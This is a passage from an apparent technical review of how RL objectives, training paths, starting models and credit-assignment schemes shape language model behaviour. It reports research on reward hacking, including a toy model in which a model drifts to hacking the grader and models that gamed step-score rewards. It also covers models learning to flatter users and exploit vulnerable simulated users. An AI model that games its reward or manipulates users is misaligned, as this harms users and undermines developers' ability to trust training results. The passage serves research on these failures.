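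A guarantee that training will eventually find the best action may still be of little use in practice. In one simulation, a policy chose among 20 actions with very noisy rewards. The best action was worth about 0.97, but the policy initially chose one worth 0.95 about 88 per cent of the time. It took around eight million updates to switch to the best action. A run that stopped earlier would have earned almost the same reward as the full run but chosen a different action nearly every time.

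These results show that the path can determine the outcome even when the objective has a single best policy. They are weaker evidence about current language models. GRPO and PPO usually keep their baselines close to the expected reward, which avoids the most dangerous baselines. However, the 2023 proof uses the true expected reward and does not cover algorithms that have to estimate it. Most of the failures also end in a policy that earns less reward than the best one, which a developer may be able to see on the training curve.

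### Choosing among equally good policies

Training can also favour one kind of solution consistently, rather than through random differences between runs. This tendency is called the implicit bias of the algorithm. If an algorithm always reaches the same solution, its results are predictable, but a developer who changes the algorithm may still get a different model.

Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, studied a simple actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their expected return. When several actions are tied for best, many policies are optimal, and the one with the highest entropy chooses evenly among them. They proved that, with high probability, the policy being trained stays within a fixed KL divergence of this highest-entropy optimum throughout training, although an even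 split earns no more reward than any other. The bound is ln k + 1/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor.

This limit is loose. With four actions and γ = 0.9, it is about 101, which would allow the probability of an equally good action to fall far below one in a trillion. The term ln k reflects the method's starting policy, which chooses all actions equally often. A language model begins RL with strong preferences, so a similar result for language models would presumably keep the model near those preferences rather than near an even split.

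*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the training process clearly affects behaviour outside training. A controller has to bring a moving system to rest, and its action is a linear function of the system's state, which is a list of numbers. Training begins from only a few starting states, so infinitely many controllers minimise the training cost, and they differ in how they handle other starting states. Razin and colleagues proved that a controller learns nothing about directions that the system never enters during training. It can learn to handle directions the system does enter, even though the training objective doesn't require this.

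In one construction, an uncontrolled system moves through its coordinates in a circle. In a version with five coordinates, training always starts at the first. A controller is optimal if it stops the system there immediately, whatever it would do elsewhere. This is true whether an episode lasts 5 steps or 45, so changing the length doesn't change which controllers are optimal. But the untrained controller doesn't stop the system, so the system visits all five coordinates and the controller learns something about each of them from the first update.

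With the learning rate that Razin and colleagues use in their proof, that one update minimizes the training objective. On the four coordinates where training never starts, it also reduces the average squared error to 30 per cent of its original level with 5-step episodes and to 1.2 per cent with 45-step episodes. The controller learns about these coordinates because its early mistakes take the system to them. If it could already stop the system from the first coordinate, the system would never visit the others and the controller would learn nothing about them.

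This result meets the test of an unchanged optimum more cleanly than most experiments on language models, because the system is linear and the updates are exact, so the result doesn't depend on sampling noise. Razin and colleagues also saw controllers extrapolate in experiments with non-linear systems and neural networks. Their proof rules out a familiar explanation from supervised learning, that gradient descent on a linear model picks the solution with the smallest parameters. Here, the controller with the smallest parameters does nothing in the directions where training never started.

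### Staying close to the starting model

The feedback between a model's behaviour and its training data can trap a run, but it can also keep it near its starting point. *RL's Razor* argues that when many policies solve a task, RL on the model's own responses tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the original model. The argument covers rewards of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Keeping only the original model's correct responses and rescaling their probabilities gives the closest policy that is always correct. The paper's theorem states that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the closest such policy that the model can represent.

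Suppose a model initially gives a correct answer in a confident tone 30 per cent of the time, a correct answer in a doubtful tone 10 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The closest policy that is always correct gives the confident answer 75 per cent of the time and the doubtful one 25 per cent. As β shrinks to zero, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches the same split. If the theorem applied exactly to real training, the reward and the starting model would determine the outcome, and the path would hardly matter.

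However, the proof assumes that each update reaches the best available fit to the current correct responses, or that the total shortfall over all updates is finite. An ordinary gradient step moves only part of the way to that fit. *RL's Razor* also warns that neural networks may not meet the proof's geometric conditions, which could prevent exact convergence.

The difference appears even in the example with three responses. Under plain policy gradient, a response's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The confident answer's score therefore rises three times as fast as the doubtful one's at first, although both answers earn the same reward. If the steps are very small and the gradients exact, a model that has reached 99 per cent accuracy gives the confident answer 95 per cent of the time and the doubtful one 4 per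 cent. Natural policy gradient raises both scores equally, so at the same accuracy the model gives the confident answer about 74 per cent of the time and the doubtful one about 25 per cent. It therefore expresses doubt about six times as often as the model trained with plain policy gradient, despite the same starting model, objective and accuracy. In a language model, responses share parameters, so the sizes of these effects would differ.

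*RL's Razor* compares RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. It trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. The RL runs used GRPO with 64 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them. RL also changed the model's internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs less. At similar accuracy on the new task, their similarity to the original model's representations was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means identical.

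A further comparison on the science questions tested why GRPO and supervised fine-tuning gave different results. A simple form of RL that trained the model only on its own correct responses performed much like GRPO. A method that used both correct and incorrect responses from other sources performed much like supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore came from whether the model learned from its own responses, not from whether it also learned from mistakes.

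Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers has a different optimum from RL, so this comparison doesn't isolate the path. Two other results in *RL's Razor* suggest that where training ends matters more than the path. In a small image network, a curve based on KL divergence from the original model explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method, compared with 71 per cent for the language models. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. When the two methods aimed at the same distribution of responses, the path therefore made little difference, at least to the loss of old skills. The experiments did not test whether the path affected honesty or other values.

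### What larger batches and smaller steps can fix

A defender of the objective view can reply that the examples with one sample per update exaggerate the role of luck. Averaging over many responses brings each update closer to its expected value, and small steps let later samples correct errors from earlier ones.

This reply largely holds for the baseline example. With rewards of 1 and 0.7, equal starting probabilities and no baseline, a single sample moves the policy in the wrong direction half the time. With 64 samples, this happens about 8 per cent of the time. Smaller steps also helped in a two-action experiment by Chung and colleagues, which used natural policy gradient and a deliberately bad baseline. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the policy settled on the wrong action in 22 per cent of runs with the largest steps, 14 per cent with medium steps and 5 per cent with the smallest.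 Runs with smaller steps took longer to settle on either action.

A larger batch makes failure less likely, but an algorithm that commits too fast can still fail. Mei and colleagues point out that their results also hold when an algorithm samples any fixed number of responses per update. Chung and colleagues found that plain policy gradient, which is certain to recover eventually, could also stay near a worse policy for a long time when they gave it a bad baseline.

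Rare responses are a harder problem for this reply. Suppose a model gives a particular response to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts. If training visits the prompt ten times and samples 64 responses each time, the response will appear in about 6 per cent of runs. The expected update includes it, but the actual updates in the other 94 per cent of runs do not. If the response earns a high reward and the model can learn to repeat it, two runs with the same settings can diverge because only one of them happened to produce it.

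Larger batches also don't remove the differences between recipes that remain when the updates are exact. Averaging away the noise only makes runs of one recipe more alike. In the control task, the length of the training episodes changed what the controller learned about unfamiliar starting states. In the example with confident and doubtful answers, plain and natural policy gradient gave different results without any sampling.

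## The case that the starting model decides

A language model begins RL with strong habits, and on the third view these habits explain most of what it ends up valuing. If this view is right, a developer who wants an honest model should work mainly on pretraining and early fine-tuning.

Several experiments are consistent with this view. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), RL on models pretrained on known mixtures of mathematical data amplified one style of answer from the mixture while the others collapsed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. Geodesic, which tries to build starting models that stay aligned through RL, considers long RL runs a likely source of misalignment and believes nobody has yet seriously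 tested how much protection a good start gives.

Amplification alone doesn't show that the starting model decides the outcome, because the reward may determine which habits are amplified. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied models that could reason either forwards or backwards through a problem. After RL, the share of forward reasoning closely matched the share of training problems that suited it, whether that was 50, 75 or 90 per cent. The starting model already had both strategies, and the training problems determined how often it used each after RL. The third view makes a distinctive prediction only where the reward favours neither of two habits.

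### How a small lead grows

Geodesic's toy model covers this case. A policy chooses among three responses, two of which earn the same reward while the third earns less. As with the confident and doubtful answers, the more probable of the two good responses gets the larger increase in its score. That makes it more probable still, and its next increase is larger again. If p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities, r is their reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward, then with exact gradients and very small steps

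d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)·(r − r̄)

The right-hand side is positive as long as the first response is ahead and the policy sometimes fails. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that the ratio keeps rising throughout training.

Suppose a model initially gives one good response 6 per cent of the time and the other 4 per cent, and fails otherwise. Once RL has raised its success rate to 99 per cent, it gives the first response 91.5 per cent of the time and the second 7.5 per cent. If it starts with the same 6 to 4 ratio but already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, it ends at about 70 and 29 per cent. The first response's lead grows only while the model can still gain reward, so in this setup RL exaggerates existing habits most on tasks that the model is initially bad at.

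When Geodesic started many runs with the two good responses equally likely, however, sampling led some runs to favour one response and some the other. This effect was weaker with larger batches and smaller steps. The toy model therefore supports the path view when the two responses start equally likely, and the third view when they don't.

Geodesic also considers a model that can either attempt tasks faithfully, earning an average reward of 0.8, or hack the grader, earning 1 every time. Early on, when almost every response fails, a response's score rises roughly in proportion to its probability times its reward. The score for faithful attempts therefore rises faster if they are more than 1.25 times as likely as hacks. But as the model's average reward approaches 0.8, faithful attempts no longer earn more than average, while hacks still earn 0.2 more. The starting model thus determines which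 behavior is learned first, but with enough further training the higher reward leads the model to hacking. The behavior users get depends on when the developer stops training. With small batches, the model may also sample a hack early and learn it, even from a start that looks safe under exact gradients.

The toy model has one task, three responses and a separate score for each response, whereas a language model's responses share parameters. Geodesic lists more responses, more tasks and other parameterisations as open extensions. The toy model also has no KL penalty. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* points out that with a KL penalty, equally rewarded responses keep exactly their starting odds at the optimum. The starting model would still decide which of them is more likely, but a lead of 6 to 4 would stay at 6 to 4 instead of growing.

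Barzdukas and colleagues built a version with real language models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate three policies that answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The three policies appeared in the fine-tuning data in the ratio 80:15:5. They then ran RL on questions dated 2025, which rewards the 2025 and 2026 policies equally because both answer them. Afterwards, the model followed the 2025 policy 81 per cent of the time, so that policy led the 2026 one by at least 4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the data. This fits a modest rich-get-richer effect, although the model's starting odds may have differed from those in the data. A second round of RL used questions dated 2026, which only the 2026 policy answers. It raised that policy's share to 96 per cent, so the starting preference didn't last once the rewards differed.

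### Changing the start on purpose

A direct test is to change how likely a behaviour is before RL and compare the results afterwards. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, did this with a line from a film. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the line more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unmodified. All three then went through RL that rewarded the exact line. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained it before and after RL.

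| Model | Raised start | Unmodified start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.5 → 99.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.5 → 10.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 |

The copies trained to avoid the line never produced it, before or after RL. These effects are large, but they seem to depend on whether the starting rate is above a threshold. Qwen2-7B reached the same final rate whether it started at 3.5 or 28.8 per cent. A model that produces the line 3.5 per cent of the time will include it in about one in four groups of eight responses, compared with about one in 25 at a rate of 0.5 per cent. Below some rate, successes are too rare for the model to learn from in a run of practical length. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that, with a group baseline, a model learns as little from a prompt it always gets wrong as from one it always gets right.

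A denser reward can lower the threshold. Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition mathematics problem, which it initially solved 3.9 per cent of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2 per cent, while adding partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 per cent. A copy that started with a higher success rate reached about 86 per cent with either reward. Partial credit may have changed which solutions score highest, since a correct answer that skips the credited steps could score lower, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of a denser reward. It does show that a low starting probability doesn't always prevent a model from learning a solution. However, a copy trained to avoid the answer never solved the problem, even though its average reward under partial credit rose to about 0.6.

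Both tasks rewarded the behaviour being tested. A random reward is closer to the question about values, because it makes every policy equally good. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to two models on about 100 mathematics prompts each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had strong mathematical habits, improved on mathematics benchmarks. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 3, another open model, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on school-level word problems. Neither reward carried any information, so the difference plausibly comes from the starting models. The choice of prompts also mattered, since most of Qwen's gains disappeared when its training prompts covered a broad range of topics.

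### Eight seeds, one token

The strongest evidence against the view that the learning path determines the outcome comes from an experiment on small transformers in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. The model has to name a token from the correct class, and each class contains two tokens that earn the same reward. Before RL, the model's preferred token depends on the preceding text. After RL without a KL penalty, it favours one token of the pair regardless of the text.

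The experiment used three pretrained models, three classes and two ways of computing the update (GRPO and the exact gradient), with eight RL seeds for each of the 18 combinations. In 17 combinations, all eight seeds settled on the same token. If each seed's token were chosen at random, all eight would match less than 1 per cent of the time. GRPO and the exact gradient favoured the same token for all nine pairings of model and class, although the exact gradient involves no sampling of responses.

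If the path view were right, chance differences in early sampling should send some runs towards one token and some towards the other, and there would be no reason to expect the exact gradient to agree with GRPO. The objective can't explain the result either, because the two tokens earn the same reward. Something in the pretrained network had settled the choice before RL began. In the one exception, two of the eight GRPO seeds ended up with the other token. The shift towards a single token was slow in that case, so sampling noise had more influence.

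However, the winning token was often not the one the model had preferred on average. The two matched in only five of the nine combinations of model and class, about as many as expected by chance. Geodesic's toy model would predict more matches. The paper attributes the mismatch to shared parameters, which link the updates for different texts, so that a slight asymmetry inside the network can grow into a preference that applies everywhere. If that is right, the starting model can decide the outcome even when developers can't predict it from the model's behaviour before RL.

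The agreement also covers only which token won, and the GRPO and exact-gradient runs differed in how completely it won. On a scale where 1 means the original text-dependent preferences are intact, GRPO runs ended between 0.39 and 0.51, and exact-gradient runs between 0.11 and 0.16. Part of this gap may be a difference in speed, because the exact gradient also moved faster.

Larger models behaved differently. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, RL without a penalty multiplied the log-odds of existing preferences by ten to twenty, and no run collapsed onto one token per class. Multiplying the log-odds by ten turns a 2 to 1 preference into about 1,000 to 1. These results are much closer to Geodesic's toy, but the eight-seed comparison covered only the small transformers.

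### One start, different environments

If the starting model alone decided the final values, a model that resisted harmful behaviour in one RL environment should tend to resist it in others. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train each of 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments. A language model played the user and supplied the reward. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers that were bad for them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated these users than the others.

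In an environment where the model acted as a therapist, larger models became less exploitative, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other two environments, which involved general advice and political questions, larger models tended to be more harmful, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the general-advice environment step by step. Giving the model the role of a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. After they also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the correlation came close to the one in the therapy environment.

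They trace the protection in the therapy environment to earlier safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chat training became about as exploitative there as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. They didn't repeat this comparison in the other environments, so the evidence for the reversal is strong for model size but only indirect for safety training. The reversal still limits the third view, because the same starting models ranked in nearly opposite orders depending on the RL environment. The starting model seems to provide a way of responding to training pressure rather than a fixed set of values.

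The differences were also hard to predict. Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no gap between the two kinds of user, but the 4-billion model ended with a larger gap than the other two. A standard test of sycophancy predicted harm well in the general-advice environment, but not in the therapy one.

### What would separate the start from the path

The learning path can have a strong effect even when the starting model does too. Suppose two starting models are each trained with two RL recipes that have the same optimum. Model A ends up flattering users 10 per cent of the time with the first recipe and 30 per cent with the second, while model B does so 60 and 80 per cent of the time. The starting model accounts for 86 per cent of the variance, yet a developer who only has model A would get three times as much flattery by picking the second recipe instead of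 the first.

Experiments on a single pretrained model can't show how much the starting model and the learning path each contribute to the final values. If every run ends the same way, the starting model may be responsible, or the reward and algorithm may lead any starting model to that result. If the runs end differently, the path matters, but its importance relative to the starting model remains unknown. *SimHack* (2026) reports that changing the curriculum, the number of sampled responses or the learning rate can markedly alter how reward hacking develops from the same initial policy, and concludes that the initial policy alone can't predict when hacking takes over. But it measures the step at which half of responses hack, so two recipes could differ on that measure and still reach the same final policy.

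The better design trains each of several starting models in several ways. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) did this by varying the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. With seven pretraining seeds and 14 fine-tuning seeds for each, the pretraining seed explained 89.9 per cent of the variance in how well models generalised. With 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds, the figure was 73.6 per cent. Such percentages depend on how much the starting models vary, and this study varied fine-tuning seeds, not RL recipes. The study also suggests that the starting model itself depends on the path pretraining took. When it recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten pretraining runs, neither the weights nor the data order from a good run reliably produced good results when paired with those from other runs.

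Testing this for values would require several closely related starting models, several RL recipes with the same optimum, and several seeds for each combination of model and recipe. The trained models would need to be compared at equal reward and equal distance from their starting models. Geodesic suggests that the starting models could be made by fine-tuning copies of one model so that different shares of their responses show a trait that the reward ignores, such as calling software bugs "goblins". Researchers could then plot the trait's final frequency in new situations against its initial frequency, with one curve per recipe. If the curves rise steeply and coincide, the starting model determines the outcome. If they rise but lie apart, both the starting model and the recipe matter. If they separate only over a narrow range of initial frequencies, the recipe matters mainly for models that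 begin close to a boundary between two outcomes.

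## Do denser rewards and finer credit change what is learned?

A single reward at the end of a long response gives little information about which words led to it. Developers can add rewards along the way or divide the final reward among tokens or steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 69 papers on this problem between January 2024 and July 2026. If the objective determines a model's values, such methods should bring the model to the same policy sooner. But crediting different tokens could build different habits if the learning path determines those values, even when the best policy stays the same.

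Many extra rewards can't be used to test which of these views is right, because they change which behaviour scores highest. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists bonuses for response length, format, style and grammar, and warns that each one gives the policy something new to exploit. A fair test needs a scheme that only redistributes the existing reward.

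### Spreading the reward by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed an early scheme of this kind, attention-based credit (ABC), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model is usually a transformer, and its attention weights set how much it draws on each token when it computes the score. ABC takes the weights from the last layer, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response, and gives each token that share of the reward. If a response receives a reward of 0.8 and the word "Yes" has a weight of 0.4, that word gets 0.32, and the rewards for all the tokens still add up to 0.8.

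Chan and colleagues compared ABC with ordinary RLHF, using the same PPO settings for both. They also included a control that spread the reward evenly over all tokens. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Even spread | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6B) | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
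| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7B) | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

On film reviews, ABC matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. With longer reviews, of up to 160 tokens, more of the ordinary runs failed, although those that succeeded did about as well as with short reviews. Both ABC and the even spread stayed stable, so much of the benefit at that length came from having some reward at every token rather than from singling out the tokens that mattered.

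ABC also earned more reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every distance from the reference model. Two runs at the same optimum would have the same reward and the same distance, so at least one of these runs had not reached it. On new prompts in the dialogue task, an automated judge preferred ABC's answers 69 per cent of the time. But the ABC model had also earned more reward in training, so this may only show that its optimisation had progressed further. Yang and colleagues note that such judges favour long answers, and only a comparison of response lengths could rule out length as an explanation.

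Chan and colleagues argue that ABC preserves the optimal policy because it is a form of potential-based shaping. But the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state, and theirs includes the reward of the finished response, which depends on tokens the model hasn't written yet. ABC still preserves the policy that maximizes total reward, because it leaves each response's total unchanged. However, PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that point on, not with the total.

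The way the algorithm uses each token's share of the reward can change the final policy substantially, even when the total reward is the same. In the earlier essay example with β at 0.5, the best policy flatters the user about 40 per cent of the time. Suppose the honest and flattering replies differ only in their last token, which always gets a tenth of the attention. Flattery earns 0.5 more in total, but only 0.05 of that goes to the last token. The rest goes to earlier tokens, which are the same in both replies. The KL penalty on the last token still applies in full. Even with exact expected-return estimates, training would settle at odds of 0.25 × exp(0.05/0.5), which means flattering about 22 per cent of the time.

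### Using the reward model's running score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this problem. Their method, also called RED, asks the reward model for a score after every token and gives each token the change in that score:

reward for token t = R(x, y₁…y_t) − R(x, y₁…y_{t−1})

where R is the reward model's score for the prompt x and the response so far. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving R(x, y) − R(x), the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the best policy is unchanged, with or without a KL penalty. In the essay example, the last token would get the full difference of 0.5, because the running score before it is the same for both replies.

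Li and colleagues also prove that when estimates of expected return are exact, each token's advantage is the same with and without RED. Any benefit must therefore come from how RED affects noise or errors in the estimates. PPO learns these estimates, and they are poor early in training. As in Wiewiora's result for Q-learning, the extra rewards act like a change to the estimates, so RED gives PPO a better initial estimate of how a half-written response will turn out.

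The next table compares PPO with and without RED on question answering. Reward is the average score on test prompts. The other columns give the percentage of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, that each trained model won or lost against its own starting model.

| Base model | Reward | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 → 3.48 | 33.5 → 59.5 | 31.5 → 20.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 → 5.63 | 38.0 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 31.5 |
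| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 → 4.50 | 28.5 → 33.5 | 22.0 → 28.5 |

RED raised the reward for all three models, but it clearly improved results in the GPT-4 evaluation only for LLaMA-7B. For the other two, wins and losses rose together, so the margin hardly changed. On summaries, LLaMA-7B's reward rose only from 0.218 to 0.222, while its win rate rose from 56.5 to 65.5 per cent. Reward and judged quality don't track each other closely enough here to use one as a measure of the other.

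Li and colleagues also tested ABC, which did worse than plain PPO. On question answering with LLaMA-7B, it ended with a reward of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for PPO and 3.48 for RED. If all three methods share an optimum, at least two of them stopped far short of it. Li and colleagues attribute ABC's result to inaccurate attention weights, but the gap between total reward and token credit described above is another possible cause.

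Intermediate rewards can help even when they are imprecise, as the even spread did in ABC's dialogue task. Another RED experiment added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last one. The model still earned more reward than it did with a single final reward.

Some methods labelled "potential-based" still change which policy is optimal. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) adds a learned term built from differences between token-level potentials. Nothing sets the final potential to zero, so responses with a higher final potential receive more reward. Since Chu trains the term to score preferred responses above rejected ones, it acts as a second reward model. Chu reports that ratings by GPT-4 rose by 4 per cent for honesty and 9 per cent for safety, but the changed objective could explain both gains.

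### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward can also be hard to learn from because it gives similar scores to the responses the model produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt. Reward variance is separate from accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, however small the gap between their scores.

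Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.505 and 0.495. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the advantages are ±0.5 with the first and ±0.005 with the second. The initial policy update is therefore 100 times smaller with the second model. With that model, the objective is nearly flat around the current policy, because shifting probability from one response to the other barely changes the average reward.

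Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. In this example, the variance differs by a factor of 10,000, so the bound differs by a factor of about 22. They show that low variance limits both the size of the gradient at the start and how fast it can grow. The proof needs the limit on growth because a gradient that starts small could otherwise increase quickly.

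They tested the idea with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a strong public reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of response pairs. Two of these were almost equally accurate on pairs from an existing dataset, at 75.8 and 76.2 per cent, but their variances were 0.555 and 0.314. Their accuracies on the policy's own responses differed more, at 64.0 and 58.7 per cent. A sixth reward model kept the true reward's ranking, so it was perfectly accurate, but its scores were squeezed together, so its variance was only 0.111. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did.

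Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. In the first couple of passes, some of the imperfect reward models improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, their benefit levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed as the policy began to exploit their errors, so which reward model looked best depended on when training stopped.

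It also depended on the initial policy. Suppose two answers are both excellent, and each of two reward models gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that often writes the first answer gets a clear signal from the reward model that scores it highly. It learns almost nothing from the other reward model, which gives nearly everything the policy writes the same low score. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second answer. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this, and they found the same dependence when they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models. No single reward model was best for every starting model. One of the four gave the highest variance for every starting model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best true reward.

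Squeezing the scores together changes only the path, and not the optimum, if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the optimum changes too. When β is 0.1 and the reference model gives two responses equal probability, the optimal policy makes the better response about 22,000 times as likely as the worse one if their scores are 1 and 0, but only 1.1 times as likely if the scores are 0.505 and 0.495. Squeezing the scores has the same effect as raising β. The experiments also measured only reward and distance from the starting model.

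Even so, the mechanism could affect which rewarded traits a model acquires before training stops. If correct answers score far above wrong ones, but honest answers score only slightly above flattering ones, a short run may improve accuracy but barely reduce flattery. On the objective view, the model is only learning honesty more slowly, but if the developer stopped training early, users would get a model that still flatters them.

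### When step scores change the goal

Process reward models score each step of a solution, whereas outcome rewards depend on the whole response or its final answer. Zhang treats process reward models as a form of credit assignment, which is accurate when the step scores add up to the final reward, as RED's do. If a separately trained model scores each step on whether it looks correct, those scores aren't guaranteed to add up to the final reward, and summing them creates a new objective.

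If a correct solution has three steps that each score 0.8, and a padded response has ten steps that each score 0.5, the totals are 2.4 and 5, so a policy that maximises the sum should pad. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) propose using the lowest step score instead. The correct solution then gets 0.8 and the padded one 0.5. Their method, PURE, approximates the minimum by giving low-scoring steps much more weight.

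One of their training examples shows how this affects credit. The response has three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six steps of solution, with the first mistake in the fifth step. For each step, the table gives the sum of that step's score and the scores of later steps, excluding the baseline and KL penalty.

| Step | Summed scores | PURE |
|---|---|---|
| First thinking step | 2.54 | −0.14 |
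| First wrong step | −1.07 | −0.32 |

With summed scores, the update makes the thinking steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely. The three thinking steps alone add up to 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole response, so the model can score higher by thinking and never attempting a solution. Cheng and colleagues saw models learn to do this. PURE instead makes every step of the failed response less likely, and the first wrong step most of all.

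Using the minimum doesn't remove every way to exploit the reward. In the same example, the lowest score among the thinking steps is 0.75, while the lowest in the full response is −0.70, so stopping early would still score higher than making a mistake. Cheng and colleagues also describe models that cut their responses to one step or none, and they use a different baseline to prevent the one-step failure.

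In experiments with three Qwen2.5 base models, training on summed scores collapsed almost immediately, while PURE matched the performance of training on verifiable rewards with about 30 per cent as many steps. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with PURE plus verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems, and averaged 53.3 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. These effects are large, but the two ways of combining scores favour different responses, so the results are evidence that the objective matters and can't show that the path does. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find that process rewards often help to choose among finished answers, but that their advantage is less clear during RL, where noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

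### Dividing by length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but its original form still treats responses differently by length. It averages over the tokens in each response, as the formula in *Beyond Token Length* (2025) shows, so each response's advantage is divided by its length. A long wrong answer can therefore receive a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways. It is right 20 per cent of the time, so with a large group the baseline is 0.2.

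| Response | Probability | Tokens | Advantage | Advantage ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 500 | +0.8 | +0.0016 |
| Short and wrong | 40% | 100 | −0.2 | −0.0020 |
| Long and wrong | 40% | 1,000 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |

Both wrong answers earn the same reward, but the short one gets ten times the penalty of the long one. The long one can even become more likely, because probabilities must add up to one and lowering the short wrong answer's probability raises the total for the other responses. If each response has its own score, as in the earlier examples, the update pushes a response up if its weight in the last column is above the policy's average weight of −0.00056, and down if it is below. The long wrong answer is above that average, and its probability initially rises, whereas it would fall without the division.

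*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, response length at first rose with reward under both methods, but Dr. GRPO kept it from growing out of control. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. *R²PO* (2026) found a smaller effect from ordinary GRPO. After 100 training steps, the average wrong answer on 100 school-level problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. Part of that growth could be because the problems the model still gets wrong are harder and need longer answers.

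If the model can learn to answer every question correctly, doing so is the best outcome with or without GRPO's division by response length. Among correct answers, though, the division favours shorter ones by giving them more weight. The credit rule can therefore change response length even though the reward doesn't depend on it, which supports a limited form of the path view. But if the model can't learn to answer some questions correctly, the division can also change where training ends, and comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO on real problems doesn't distinguish the two cases.

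### Dividing by the standard deviation

Davis and Recht showed that dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the division multiplies the advantages by about three when one response in a group of eight is correct, and by two when four are. Dr. GRPO removes this division, so it undoes the change in how much each question counts.

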